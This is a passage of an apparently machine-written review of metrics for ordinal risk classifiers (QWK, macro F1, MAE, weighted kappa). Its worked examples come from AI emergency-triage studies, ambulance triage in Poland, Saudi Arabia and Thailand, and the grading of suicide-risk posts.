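| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.198 | 0.159 | 53.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.135 | 0.124 | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.173 | 0.123 | 47.1% |
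| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.179 | 0.052 | 62.1% |
| Always level 3 | 0.119 | 0 | 47.6% |

Macro F1 and QWK rank the models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). The under-triage rate gives a different order, and its rank correlation is 0.34 with macro F1 and 0.36 with QWK. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is first on macro F1 and QWK but fourth on under-triage. Qwen3.5-9B has the lowest under-triage rate but is sixth on macro F1 and seventh on QWK.

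MedGemma, a small model specialised for medicine, has the third-lowest under-triage rate but the worst macro F1. It never assigns level 4 or 5, the least urgent levels, so it can't under-triage patients who belong at level 3, 4 or 5. Its low under-triage rate reflects this as well as any skill at recognising urgent patients. The results don't include over-triage rates, which would show how often it rates patients as more urgent than they are.

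Every model beats the constant guess on macro F1 and QWK, though MedGemma and GLM-4.7-Flash do so only narrowly on one of the two. Three models under-triage more often than the constant guess. One of them, gpt-oss-20B, has a respectable QWK of 0.321 but rates more than half of patients as less urgent than they are, so a hospital that chose by QWK alone could pick a model that under-triages most of its patients.

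Macro F1 has its own weakness here. Only about 13 of the 4,041 visits are at level 5, which implies about three among the 1,013 used for testing. The F1 score for level 5 makes up one fifth of each model's macro F1, and its recall depends on those few patients. One different answer could therefore reorder models with close scores, such as the two Qwen3.6 models at 0.297 and 0.293. Macro-averaged MAE would have the same problem.

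Zhu and colleagues also looked at how far each under-triage was from the recorded level. The models rank differently depending on the size of error counted, and GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 make fewer multi-level under-triage errors than several open-weight models. The researchers compared each model's stated confidence in its correct predictions with its confidence when it gave level 4 or 5 to a patient at level 1 or 2. Most models with enough of these errors to compare were at least as confident in them as in their correct predictions. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made these errors, so their low confidence could help staff decide which patients to reassess.

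## Emergency triage in Lille, where most errors were distant

French emergency departments use a scale called FRENCH (French Emergency Nurses Classification in Hospital). Its six steps run from level 1, for immediate threats to life, to level 5, for patients who can safely wait, with level 3 split into 3A and 3B. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with triage nurses on this scale at Lille University Hospital. The study covers only 657 of the 73,236 visits over seven months in 2024, or 0.9%, because it needed recordings of nurses interviewing patients and fewer than ten nurses volunteered to make them.

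Three senior emergency physicians assigned the reference labels after reading each transcript and the patient's vital signs, without seeing the nurse's decision. They disagreed about 155 patients and settled those cases by discussion and majority vote.

URGENTIAPARSE, the model with the best published results, combines XGBoost with FlauBERT, a small French language model from 2020. TRIAGEMASTER is a simple neural network that takes a numerical summary of the text as input. EMERGINET learns to place each patient's data close to the correct triage level in a shared mathematical space. The researchers trained all three on 526 patients and kept 131 for validation.

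| Measure | URGENTIAPARSE | EMERGINET | TRIAGEMASTER | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 82.0% | 55.4% | 30.3% |
| Within-one accuracy | 92.8% | 86.0% | 69.6% | 49.8% |
| MAE | 0.228 | 0.401 | 0.637 | 1.393 |
| Root mean square error | 0.790 | 0.979 | 1.180 | 1.834 |
| QWK | 0.800 | 0.560 | 0.370 | 0.080 |
| Rank correlation | 0.802 | 0.602 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| Composite score | 2.514 | 0.438 | −3.511 | −4.343 |

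Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the mean squared distance between prediction and reference label.

### Recovering the size of the errors

URGENTIAPARSE was exactly right for 90.0% of patients and within one level for 92.8%, so only 2.8% of its predictions were one level off and 7.2% were two or more levels off. MAE gives the average size of those distant errors. The one-level errors contribute 0.028 to the MAE of 0.228, and the distant errors must supply the rest:

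$$\frac{0.228 - 0.028}{0.072} \approx 2.8 \text{ levels}.$$

RMSE shows how much the distant errors vary in size. Squaring 0.790 gives 0.624. Subtracting the 0.028 contributed by one-level errors and dividing by 0.072 gives a mean squared size of about 8.3 for the distant errors. If they were all the average size, about 2.8 levels, it would be about 7.7. This small difference implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 levels, so most of the distant errors were two, three or four levels.

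The model gave the wrong triage level to about one patient in ten, and those errors averaged 2.3 levels. Lansiaux and colleagues describe the MAE of 0.228 as roughly a one-level error for every four or five patients. That pattern would produce the same MAE, but fewer, larger errors are much more worrying in an emergency department.

The same arithmetic shows mistakes in the other models' results. TRIAGEMASTER's figures imply that 14.2% of its predictions were one level off and 30.4% were two or more levels off. Its MAE would then be at least 0.142 + 2 × 0.304 = 0.75, but the published value is 0.637. EMERGINET's other figures imply an RMSE of at least 1.00, but the published value is 0.979. At least one published figure for each of these two models is therefore wrong. URGENTIAPARSE's figures are consistent with one another.

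### The patients behind the headline figures

Lansiaux and colleagues write that they report performance on the validation set. They also report that URGENTIAPARSE was right about every training patient and only about half of the validation patients, a severe case of overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples instead of learning a general pattern. Both statements cannot hold if its accuracy was 90.0%. Combining the two sets, however, gives

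$$\frac{526 \times 1.0 + 131 \times 0.5}{657} \approx 0.900.$$

Other details suggest that the headline figures cover all 657 patients. A within-one accuracy of 92.8% corresponds to 610 patients out of 657. No whole number of patients out of 131 gives that percentage, and neither does an average over three training runs, which is how the researchers calculated their results. They also calculated recall for levels 1 and 2 together from 90 patients, the number in the whole sample, while the validation set had only about 19.

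The model had therefore almost certainly trained on four fifths of the patients behind the headline figures. If it made no mistakes on those, all 66 of its errors came from the 131 patients it had not seen. Its accuracy on those 131 patients would be 50%, its within-one accuracy 64% and its MAE 1.15, and 36% of its predictions would be distant errors. Answering "3B" for every patient would have been right for 54% of them, with an MAE of no more than 0.74.

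The reported validation accuracies reverse the ranking of the models, with about 72% for TRIAGEMASTER, 60% for EMERGINET and 50% for URGENTIAPARSE. TRIAGEMASTER's 72% is hard to reconcile with its 55.4% in the table, so this order is uncertain too. Lansiaux and colleagues acknowledge the overfitting and say URGENTIAPARSE is not ready for clinical use. They still conclude that it outperformed the other models and the nurses, but their results don't support that for new patients.

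### Comparison with the Korean model

The XGBoost model that Song and colleagues tested in Korea was only 67.4% accurate, but 5.3% of its predictions were distant errors, compared with 7.2% for URGENTIAPARSE in Lille. Distant errors made up about 16% of all errors in Korea and 71% in Lille. Someone comparing the models by accuracy alone would not have expected the Lille model to make distant errors more often.

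The most serious limit of the comparison is that the Korean figures come from visits held back for testing. The scales also differ, and on a scale with more steps, the same clinical misjudgement can cross more boundaries and count as a larger error.

The measured size of some errors also depends on how the researchers numbered the two parts of level 3. *Improving the performance of a triage scale for chest pain patients*, a Belgian study, describes the FRENCH scale as having five levels, which treats 3A and 3B as one. The levels in the Lille study's charts run from 1 to 6, which suggests that 3A kept its own number even though no patient in the sample was at that level. If so, confusing level 2 with 3B counted as a two-level error.

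The summary figures show how much this could matter. Over 657 patients, they imply 47 distant errors whose sizes add up to 131 levels and whose squared sizes add up to 391. Only four combinations of whole numbers satisfy all three totals:

| Errors of two levels | Three levels | Four levels | Five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| 18 | 22 | 6 | 1 |
| 17 | 25 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 | 28 | 0 | 3 |

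Treating level 3 as one step would shorten an error by at most one level, so at least 28 errors (4.3% of patients and 42% of errors) would remain distant. Whether most errors were distant therefore depends on the numbering, as does whether Lille had more distant errors per patient than Korea. But under either numbering, distant errors make up a much larger share of all errors in Lille than in Korea.

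QWK values are also hard to compare across studies. URGENTIAPARSE's 0.800 is far above the Korean model's 0.476 and the 0.467 that the best of seven language models reached on 39,375 Greek patients in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*. But the 0.800 was calculated on data that included the training patients, and *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* notes that reliability also depends on how varied the patients are.

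### The nurses' score

The nurses in Lille matched the physicians for only 30.3% of patients, with a QWK of 0.08. In *FRENCH versus ESI* (Aubrion, Clanet and colleagues, 2022), sixteen experienced emergency nurses sorted 60 written cases on the same scale, which was new to them. They got 59.9% right, with a QWK of 0.77. Written cases differ from real patients, and those nurses could consult the handbook, but the gap is too large to accept without checking the Lille data.

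One problem is that Lansiaux and colleagues give the same counts for the nurses' decisions and the physicians' labels: 4, 86, 354, 118 and 95 patients at levels 1, 2, 3B, 4 and 5. If both sets of counts were right, the squared distance expected by chance would be twice the variance of the levels, or about 2.6 with the six-step numbering. The nurses' RMSE implies an observed squared distance of 3.36, so their QWK would be about 1 − 3.36/2.6 = −0.29. Their QWK would be lower with the five-step numbering.

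The researchers also mention 47 patients for whom the nurse and the physicians were more than one level apart, but the nurses' within-one accuracy of 49.8% implies about 330 such patients. Forty-seven is also the number of distant errors implied for URGENTIAPARSE, so the researchers may have mixed up the two comparisons.

The preprint and the published article differ even on who set the reference labels. The preprint, *Development and Comparative Evaluation of Three Artificial Intelligence Models* (Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues, 2025), describes two physicians and two nurses who knew whether each patient had gone home or into a ward. The published article describes three physicians who did not know this, yet the main results are the same to three decimal places. Until the researchers explain these discrepancies, the claim that a model outperformed the nurses has little support.

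### Four patients at the highest level

Only four of the 657 patients were at level 1, assuming the published counts describe the physicians' labels. A model that recognised all four would have 100% recall in the sample, but its recall among all level 1 patients could be far lower.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper on small test sets, describes a way to calculate how much lower. The Clopper–Pearson or "exact" interval contains every value of recall that the result does not rule out at a chosen level of significance. With four successes out of four, the lower end of the 95% interval is the recall $\theta$ at which four successes in a row would have a probability of 2.5%:

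$$\theta^4 = 0.025, \qquad \theta = 0.025^{1/4} \approx 0.40.$$

The interval therefore runs from about 40% to 100%. A model that misses 60% of the most critical patients would have a one-in-forty chance of finding all four. If the model had found three of the four, the interval would be 19% to 99%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that exact intervals are often wider than necessary, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) prefers the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong data. For four out of four, the Wilson interval is 51% to 100%, which is still too wide to show that a model is safe.

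Levels 1 and 2 combined form a larger group of 90 patients, for which Lansiaux and colleagues report a recall of 87.8%, with an interval of 79.2% to 93.7%. The model identified 79 of them and missed 11. But about 71 of the 90 were in the training set. If the model identified all of those correctly, it identified only 8 of the 19 outside the training set, a recall of 42% with an exact interval of roughly 20% to 67%.

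No overall measure makes up for the missing patients. Placing one level 1 patient at the opposite end of the scale adds less than 0.01 to plain MAE. Misclassifying a level 1 patient affects macro F1 more, but this makes the score depend heavily on four people. If a model had found all four with no false alarms, missing one would lower its macro F1 by 0.029. The researchers' 95% interval for URGENTIAPARSE's macro F1 extends only 0.025 either side of 0.894, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

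A model would have to recognise 36 level 1 patients without a miss for the lower end of the exact interval to exceed 90%. At the rate in this sample, finding 36 would take about 5,900 recorded visits. Even a sample that large might be unrepresentative, because nurses made the recordings when they had time for a structured interview, which probably excluded many of the patients who needed immediate treatment. Lansiaux and colleagues recommend deliberately recording more of the most serious cases, including cardiac arrests and strokes.

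### The composite score

To rank the models, the researchers added four standardised measures:

$$\text{score} = z(-\text{MAE}) + z(-\text{RMSE}) + z(\text{QWK}) + z(\text{rank correlation}).$$

Here $z$ is how many standard deviations a system is above the average of the systems compared. MAE and RMSE have minus signs so that a higher score is always better.

The composite's four parts overlap heavily. The square of RMSE is the observed squared distance in the formula for QWK, so the composite counts that distance twice. MAE summarises the same errors, and rank correlation also tends to fall as large errors become more common. None of the four separates under-triage from over-triage or shows recall at level 1. MAE, RMSE and QWK each rank the three models and the nurses in the same order as the composite does, so combining them adds no information about the ranking.

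The score also depends on which systems are in the comparison. The preprint by Lansiaux and colleagues includes the reference labels as a fifth entry, with perfect results and a score of 4.902. The published table leaves this entry out, so its four scores add up to −4.902 instead of zero. Applying the formula to the published measures gives URGENTIAPARSE a score of about 2.2 with the reference labels included and 4.0 without them, for the same predictions.

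A second analysis in the published article has the same problem. Lansiaux and colleagues trained URGENTIAPARSE on structured data alone, such as vital signs and complaint codes, and all four measures improved slightly, with MAE falling to 0.213 and QWK rising to 0.821. But its composite score fell from 2.514 in the main analysis to 1.806, because this analysis compared a different set of systems.

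The published scores don't follow from the formula either. With the reference labels included, the formula gives about −2.1 for TRIAGEMASTER and −5.3 for the nurses, instead of the published −3.5 and −4.3. Half of TRIAGEMASTER's −2.1 comes from its rank correlation of 0.005, which is doubtful. QWK can never exceed a positive Pearson correlation, so TRIAGEMASTER's QWK of 0.370 requires a Pearson correlation of at least 0.370. On a scale with so few levels, the rank correlation would normally be close to the Pearson correlation.

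The researchers also had the models predict where each patient went after emergency care: home, a short-stay unit, a ward or intensive care. EMERGINET had the highest within-one accuracy of the three models, 98.5%, but its accuracy was 2.7% and its QWK was zero. A model that predicted a short stay for every patient would get the same results. Few patients went to a short-stay unit, but that category is one step from both home and a ward, which together account for 93% of patients. Both the composite score and QWK alone ranked EMERGINET last on this task.

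## Ambulance triage in three countries and the effect of the case mix

Triage often begins before the hospital, when an ambulance crew decides how urgent a patient's condition is. In *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool*, Phattharapornjaroen, Khorram-Manesh and colleagues (2026) compared the Translational Triage Tool (TTT) with the triage methods crews already used in Poland, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. The TTT is a simple method that relies mainly on signs a responder can observe, such as breathing and consciousness. Its developers want to know whether crews could use it both every day and in disasters.

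Between October 2024 and May 2025, a trained observer at each site accompanied ambulance crews. After the crew triaged each patient in the usual way, the observer applied the TTT, and the result did not affect care. Polish crews used START, which was designed for disasters. Saudi crews used the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale, and Thai crews used the Emergency Severity Index, both of which have five levels. The TTT assigns red (most urgent), yellow or green, with black for patients who are dead or beyond help. To make the scales comparable, the researchers converted level 1 to red, level 2 to yellow and levels 3 to 5 to green.

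The table below treats the crews' decisions as the reference labels, although the study measures agreement between two methods and does not establish which was right. The QWK values are the published ones, and the other figures come from the study's counts, with black one level above red. (The study gives its Thai sample as 100 patients, but its counts add up to 101.)

| Measure | Poland | Saudi Arabia | Thailand | Pooled |
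|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients counted | 100 | 101 | 101 | 302 |
| Exact agreement | 100% | 88.1% | 90.1% | 92.7% |
| Red patients the TTT also rated red | 35 of 35 | 13 of 20 | 78 of 85 | 126 of 140 |
| MAE | 0 | 0.119 | 0.109 | 0.076 |
| Mean squared distance | 0 | 0.119 | 0.129 | 0.083 |
| Squared distance expected by chance | 0.455 | 0.994 | 0.597 | 1.022 |
| QWK | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.783 | 0.918 |

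QWK is much higher for Saudi Arabia than for Thailand, but exact agreement and MAE are both slightly better for Thailand. Recall of red is much higher in Thailand, at 92% compared with 65% in Saudi Arabia. Thailand's mean squared distance is a little higher because the TTT rated one red patient green. Most of the gap in QWK comes from the distance expected by chance, which is much smaller in Thailand because 84% of the patients there were red. The published 95% intervals overlap, at 0.806 to 0.938 for Saudi Arabia and 0.602 to 0.918 for Thailand.

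The seven Saudi patients whom the TTT moved from red to yellow included one with testicular torsion, one with diabetic ketoacidosis and one with bleeding in the upper gut. All three need prompt treatment, but a patient with any of them can still breathe normally. Phattharapornjaroen and colleagues conclude that the TTT would be unsafe as a replacement for routine triage, despite its high QWK of 0.881.

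The high share of red patients in Thailand may be partly due to how the scales were converted. Level 2 is yellow under the stated rule, but the researchers describe it as red when they discuss the Thai disagreements. If the Thai team also treated level 2 as red, many of its red patients would have been yellow under the stated rule.

### Poland's perfect score

Crews in Poland rated 35 patients red and 65 yellow, and the TTT gave each patient the same rating. With no disagreements, kappa is 1 for any mix of two or more levels. Phattharapornjaroen and colleagues caution that having only two categories can inflate kappa, but a narrow range of cases usually lowers it by reducing the distance expected by chance.

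The better reason for caution is that the methods had few opportunities to differ in this sample. It included no green patients, so it could not show whether the TTT rates minor cases too high, as it did for five of the 41 green patients in Saudi Arabia. START and the TTT also follow almost the same logic, so they should agree on most patients. The observers at all three sites knew the crew's decision before applying the TTT, which the researchers think probably raised agreement.

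The study reports linear and quadratic kappas of 1.000 for Poland, but the second figure adds no information. In a table with only two categories, every error has the same size, so all weighted kappas equal ordinary kappa, as Warrens (2012) notes in *Cohen's quadratically weighted kappa is higher than linearly weighted kappa*.

The published confidence interval for Poland is also just 1.000, which implies no uncertainty. For 100 agreements in 100 cases, the exact interval described in the previous section runs from 96.4% to 100%. If the methods really disagreed on 3.6% of such patients, kappa would be about 0.92.

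### Why the pooled figure is so high

Poland's perfect agreement partly explains the high pooled QWK. Without Poland, the Saudi and Thai patients together still have a QWK of 0.905, which is higher than either country's own value.

When the two samples are combined, the errors have a mean squared distance of 0.124, midway between the two countries' figures. But most Thai patients were red and most Saudi patients were yellow or green, so two ratings picked at random from the combined sample are often far apart. This raises the mean squared distance expected by chance to 1.30, above the value for either country. The combined QWK therefore partly reflects how well the TTT separates Thai patients from Saudi ones, which ambulance crews do not need it to do.

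This credit can be large even for a rule that ignores the patients. Rating everyone in Thailand red and everyone in Saudi Arabia yellow gives a QWK of zero within each country, because the prediction never varies there, but 0.55 in the combined sample. The same can happen with any test set that combines hospitals or departments with very different patients.

Phattharapornjaroen and colleagues call a pooled kappa "methodologically indefensible" in their discussion and say each site needs its own interpretation. Yet in their results they report the pooled value of 0.918 and describe it as almost perfect agreement.

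### One classifier with two case mixes

Classifier A from the first section had a recall of 80% at every level, and all its errors were off by one level. The sample was 40% low, 30% moderate, 20% high and 10% critical. Suppose a second hospital uses the classifier on cases that are 90% low, 7% moderate, 2% high and 1% critical, and its rates of correct predictions and of each type of error stay the same at every level.

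Among 1,000 cases at the second hospital, the expected counts are:

| Reference level | Predicted low | Predicted moderate | Predicted high | Predicted critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 720 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Moderate | 7 | 56 | 7 | 0 | 70 |
| High | 0 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 20 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 727 | 238 | 25 | 10 | 1,000 |

There are 200 one-level errors, so the mean squared distance is still 0.20. But the distance expected by chance is much smaller, because the variance of the reference labels has fallen from 1.00 to 0.220 and that of the predictions from 0.956 to 0.327. With means of 1.140 and 1.318, the formula from the first section gives

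$$D_e = 0.220 + 0.327 + 0.178^2 \approx 0.579, \qquad \text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{0.20}{0.579} \approx 0.65.$$

| Measure | 40-30-20-10 mix | 90-7-2-1 mix |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall at every level | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MAE | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Macro F1 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| QWK | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| MAE of the best constant guess | 0.80 | 0.14 |

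All three kappas fall, and unweighted kappa falls most. Macro F1 also falls, because precision depends on the base rates. The second hospital has so many low cases that the 180 wrongly rated moderate outnumber the 56 cases correctly rated moderate, and precision for the moderate level drops from 0.71 to 0.24.

Accuracy and MAE stay the same only because the classifier has the same error rate at every level. If it did better on low cases than on critical ones, both measures would improve at the second hospital. Prati and Johari point out that a change in base rates can alter both the observed distance in QWK and the distance expected by chance.

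The effect can be even larger with two levels. *Asymptotic confidence intervals for the difference and the ratio* (2024) gives a formula for the weighted kappa of a diagnostic test and notes that it depends strongly on how common the disease is. If a test correctly classifies 80% of people with the disease and 80% of people without it, and both kinds of error have equal weight, the formula gives a kappa of 0.60 when half the people have the disease, 0.35 when one in ten has it, and 0.06 when one in a hundred does.

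### The dispute over base rates

Two raters can agree on nearly every case and still have a low or even negative kappa if one category is very common, because the agreement expected by chance is then also high. Statisticians have argued about this behaviour for decades. *Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects into One-or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2023) traces the criticism to a 1990 paper by Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti, among others. The statistician Kilem Gwet objects to how kappa calculates chance agreement, because it uses all the ratings to estimate how often raters would agree by guessing, as if every rating had been a guess.

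Helena Kraemer and colleagues replied in 2002 that high reliability is hard to show with any measure in a very homogeneous population. Reliability here means the ability to tell cases apart. When nearly all the cases are alike, there is little real difference to detect, and a few errors can obscure it.

The results for classifier A support this reply. At the second hospital, a program that always answers "low" would have an accuracy of 0.90 and an MAE of 0.14, both better than the classifier's. At the first hospital, the classifier does much better than any constant guess on both measures. The lower QWK shows that the classifier's predictions add less to the base rates at the second hospital. It does not mean that the classifier has become worse at recognising critical cases.

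In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two tax law experts rated the form of 28 legal summaries from 1 to 5. They gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but their QWK was −0.11. The researchers attribute this to the concentration of scores at 4 and 5, and prefer Gwet's AC2, a statistic that remains stable in such cases and gives 0.98.

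The published averages of 4.86 and 4.93 show that one expert gave four summaries a 4, the other gave two a 4, and all other scores were 5. Since the experts disagreed six times, they never gave a 4 to the same summary. They agreed that the summaries were well written, which AC2 reflects, but showed no agreement on which ones were slightly worse, which QWK reflects. With only six scores below 5, the negative QWK could easily be due to chance.

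The purpose of a risk classifier is to distinguish dangerous cases from the rest, and dangerous cases are often rare, which is a reason to keep a chance-corrected measure. But QWK values from different hospitals cannot be compared directly, and a fall in QWK over time may only mean that the patients have changed.

An evaluator with the full confusion matrix can remove much of this problem by applying the error rates at each level to a common mix of cases. With its Thai error rates and the Saudi case mix, the TTT would have a QWK of about 0.90. That is slightly above the actual Saudi value of 0.881, so the order of the two countries reverses. The estimate is rough because only 15 Thai patients were yellow or green. Error rates may also change with the setting, for instance if the yellow patients in one country are closer to the boundary with red.

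### When agreement on the middle level has no effect

QWK can also be unaffected by how many cases both raters put at the middle level, which surprises people who think of it as a measure of agreement. Warrens (2012), in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, proved that this happens when the scale has an odd number of levels and one rater uses them symmetrically, choosing the lowest as often as the highest, the second lowest as often as the second highest, and so on.

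With three levels, the proof is short. Number the levels −1, 0 and 1, so that the middle is zero. Suppose that one rater puts a share $r$ of the cases at each extreme and that the other puts a share $s$ at the two extremes combined. The first rater's mean is zero because the extremes cancel. The expected squared distance is the mean square of each rater's levels, added together, minus twice the product of their means. That product is zero, and an extreme level has a square of 1, so

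$$D_e = 2r + s.$$

If $r$ and $s$ are numbers of cases instead of shares, the same formula gives the total expected squared distance. Adding a case that both raters put in the middle doesn't change $r$ or $s$. It also adds nothing to the observed distance, so QWK stays the same.

One of Warrens's examples uses this table, in which $m$ is the number of cases that both raters put in the middle:

| First rater | Second rater: low | Second rater: middle | Second rater: high | Total |
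|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Middle | 4 | $m$ | 1 | $5 + m$ |
| High | 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 12 | $9 + m$ | 8 | $29 + m$ |

The first rater uses each extreme 12 times, and the second uses the extremes 20 times in total, so the total expected squared distance is 2 × 12 + 20 = 44. The raters disagree by one level 14 times and by two levels twice, so the total observed squared distance is 14 + 2 × 4 = 22. QWK is therefore 1 − 22/44 = 0.50 for any value of $m$.

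| Cases both raters put in the middle | Exact agreement | Unweighted kappa | Linear weighted kappa | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0.165 | 0.344 | 0.500 |
| 21 | 68% | 0.459 | 0.477 | 0.500 |
| 71 | 84% | 0.565 | 0.541 | 0.500 |

The symmetry matters only because it puts one rater's mean at the middle level, and real data can come close to this. In Saudi Arabia, the crews and the TTT agreed on yellow, the middle level, for 40 patients. Removing all 40 would lower exact agreement from 88% to 80% but QWK only from 0.881 to 0.873. With 400 such patients instead of 40, exact agreement would be 97% and QWK 0.889.

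Warrens also proved that QWK is zero when the first and last rows (or columns) of the table are identical, the second and second-last are identical, and so on. In one example with 30 cases and three levels, the raters agree on 20 cases, 17 of them at the middle level, but QWK is zero and linear weighted kappa is 0.198. When one rater chooses an extreme level, the other's rating doesn't indicate which extreme it was.

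Warrens says these results are a reason to question QWK in studies of agreement and recommends linear weighted kappa to anyone who wants a single figure. The objection is strong for measuring how often two raters give the same answer, but weaker for risk levels. A system that recognises unusual patients but cannot tell a dying one from one with a minor ailment is of little use in triage, so a score of zero seems fair. Exact agreement or recall for the middle level can measure what QWK leaves out.

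### Linear and quadratic weights compared

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is usually higher than linear weighted kappa. *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter* (Van Oest, 2023) cites a comparison by Warrens of 20 tables from published studies, in which QWK was higher in 19. Warrens had already proved that QWK must be higher on a scale of three or more levels when all the errors are between neighbouring levels. In that case, unweighted kappa is the lowest of the three.

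Van Oest treats the choice as one number, the power $\gamma$ to which each distance is raised. If $O_l$ is the observed share of cases with an error of $l$ levels and $E_l$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\text{weighted kappa} = 1 - \frac{\sum_l l^{\gamma} O_l}{\sum_l l^{\gamma} E_l}.$$

A power of 1 gives linear weights and a power of 2 gives quadratic weights. Raising the power gives the largest distances more influence, so kappa tends to rise if large errors are rarer, relative to chance, than small ones. Classifier B in the first section had the opposite pattern. Its one-level errors were about a quarter as frequent as chance would produce, but its three-level errors were 92% as frequent, so its kappa fell as the power increased.

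Linear and quadratic weights both set the largest possible penalty to 1, but quadratic weights penalise every smaller error less. On a five-level scale, an error of one level gets 75% of the credit for a correct answer under linear weights and 94% under quadratic weights. Van Oest recommends quadratic weights when only major disagreements are a problem, a power below 1 when even small disagreements are serious, and linear weights when there is no clear reason to use another scheme. Researchers should choose the weights before they collect the data, since they could otherwise pick lenient ones to get a high score.

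*A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability* (2025) uses linear weighted kappa to judge how well language models score text, citing analyses from 2020 and 2021 that found it the best overall measure for ordered categories. But linear weighted kappa and QWK both depend on base rates. For classifier A, the change of hospital reduces linear weighted kappa by 0.31 and QWK by 0.25.

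Researchers also need to state which version of kappa they report. Phattharapornjaroen and colleagues write that linear kappa treats all disagreements equally, but only unweighted kappa does. The 0.701 they report as linear kappa for Thailand is unweighted kappa, and the linear kappa calculated from the counts is 0.74. Their linear values for Saudi Arabia and the pooled sample do use linear weights.

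### Testing the verbal labels

The study calls its pooled QWK "almost perfect", a term from a scale by Richard Landis and Gary Koch that many triage studies use. The first section gives the scale's top three grades. Its lower grades include slight, for values up to 0.20, and fair, for values up to 0.40. *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana* applies the same scale to unweighted, linear and quadratic kappa.

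Classifier A shows that such a label can depend on the case mix and the choice of weights. Its QWK is "almost perfect" at the first hospital and "substantial" at the second, although it rates patients at each level in the same way at both. At the second hospital, the same table gives a "fair" unweighted kappa, a "moderate" linear kappa and a "substantial" QWK. In another example from Warrens, two observers rated the degree of handicap of 100 stroke patients on six levels and gave the same rating to 65 of them. Their agreement is "substantial" with linear weights (0.780) and "almost perfect" with quadratic weights (0.907).

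The number of levels also matters. *Performance of a three-level triage scale in live triage encounters*, from Hong Kong, notes that raters are less likely to be more than one level apart on a three-level scale than on a five-level one. Converting five levels to three, as Phattharapornjaroen and colleagues did, also hides every disagreement among levels 3, 4 and 5.

Sampling can also raise the verbal label given to a QWK. In *Interrater Agreement Between Paramedic CTAS Scores and an Electronic CTAS Tool* (Slatter, Nippak and colleagues, 2026), an experienced paramedic used a smartphone app to reassess 1,651 ambulance calls in Ontario without seeing the original triage levels. The QWK was 0.78, or "substantial", but the levels matched for only 55% of calls. The researchers sampled between 300 and 352 calls from each of the five levels, which gave the ratings a wide spread. Their figures imply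 a mean squared distance of about 0.78 between the two sets of ratings. If both sets had varied only as much as the reference labels in the Korean emergency department, the same distance would give a QWK of about 0.46, or "moderate".

Slatter and colleagues also apply the labels to numbers that are not kappas. They report near-perfect agreement at level 1 (0.81) and fair agreement at level 2 (0.39), but their table identifies these values as proportions of agreement, meaning the number of calls that both sources put at a level divided by the number that at least one of them put there. The proportions imply that the paramedics agreed with the app on 270 of the 301 calls it placed at level 1 (90%) and 189 of the 318 it placed at level 2 (59%). These recall figures are easier to interpret than the labels, and they show how often the crews' level differed from the app's for urgent patients.

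An older dispute concerned the label "good", which a similar scale gives to kappas between 0.61 and 0.80. In *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS) in Saudi Arabia* (Alquraini, Awad and Hijazi, 2015), five senior and five junior nurses sorted 160 written cases. The kappa between the two groups was 0.632 without weights and 0.770 with quadratic weights. The researchers concluded that the scale had good reliability, but they also reported agreement of 52% to 61% at the individual triage levels. Unweighted kappa cannot exceed exact agreement, so those percentages must come from a different calculation, which the paper does not explain.

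In *Comment on Alquraini et al*, Mirhaghi (2015) objected that weighted kappa penalizes one-level disagreements too lightly, and that the result was too high because very urgent and non-urgent patients were rare. The first objection is sound, since each one-level disagreement on this scale receives a sixteenth of the maximum penalty. The second is doubtful because having fewer patients at the extremes leaves fewer chances for large errors but also reduces the disagreement expected by chance, which lowered QWK considerably for classifier A.

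## Suicide-risk levels in online posts, scored by seven measures

Since January 2026, a California law has required companies that run companion chatbots to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) tested how well automated systems grade suicide risk. They collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, had 21 methods grade them, and scored the results with seven measures. Every method graded the same posts, so differences in case mix don't complicate the comparison as they did in the ambulance study. Any disagreement between the measures about which method is best comes from the measures themselves.

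### The posts and their labels

The researchers copied the posts by hand during one week in May 2026. Once they seemed to have plenty of posts at one level, they favoured posts that seemed to belong to the others, so the sample's mix of levels does not reflect the forum's. Jungjin Kim, a psychiatrist and co-author, then labelled all 516 posts. His four levels draw on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), which clinicians use to grade suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

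| Level | Content of the post | Response it calls for | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Mentions suicide with no sign of personal risk, such as concern for a friend | Making sure resources are available | 127 (24.6%) |
| Ideation | Passive thoughts of death or hopelessness, without a plan | Safety planning and follow-up | 54 (10.5%) |
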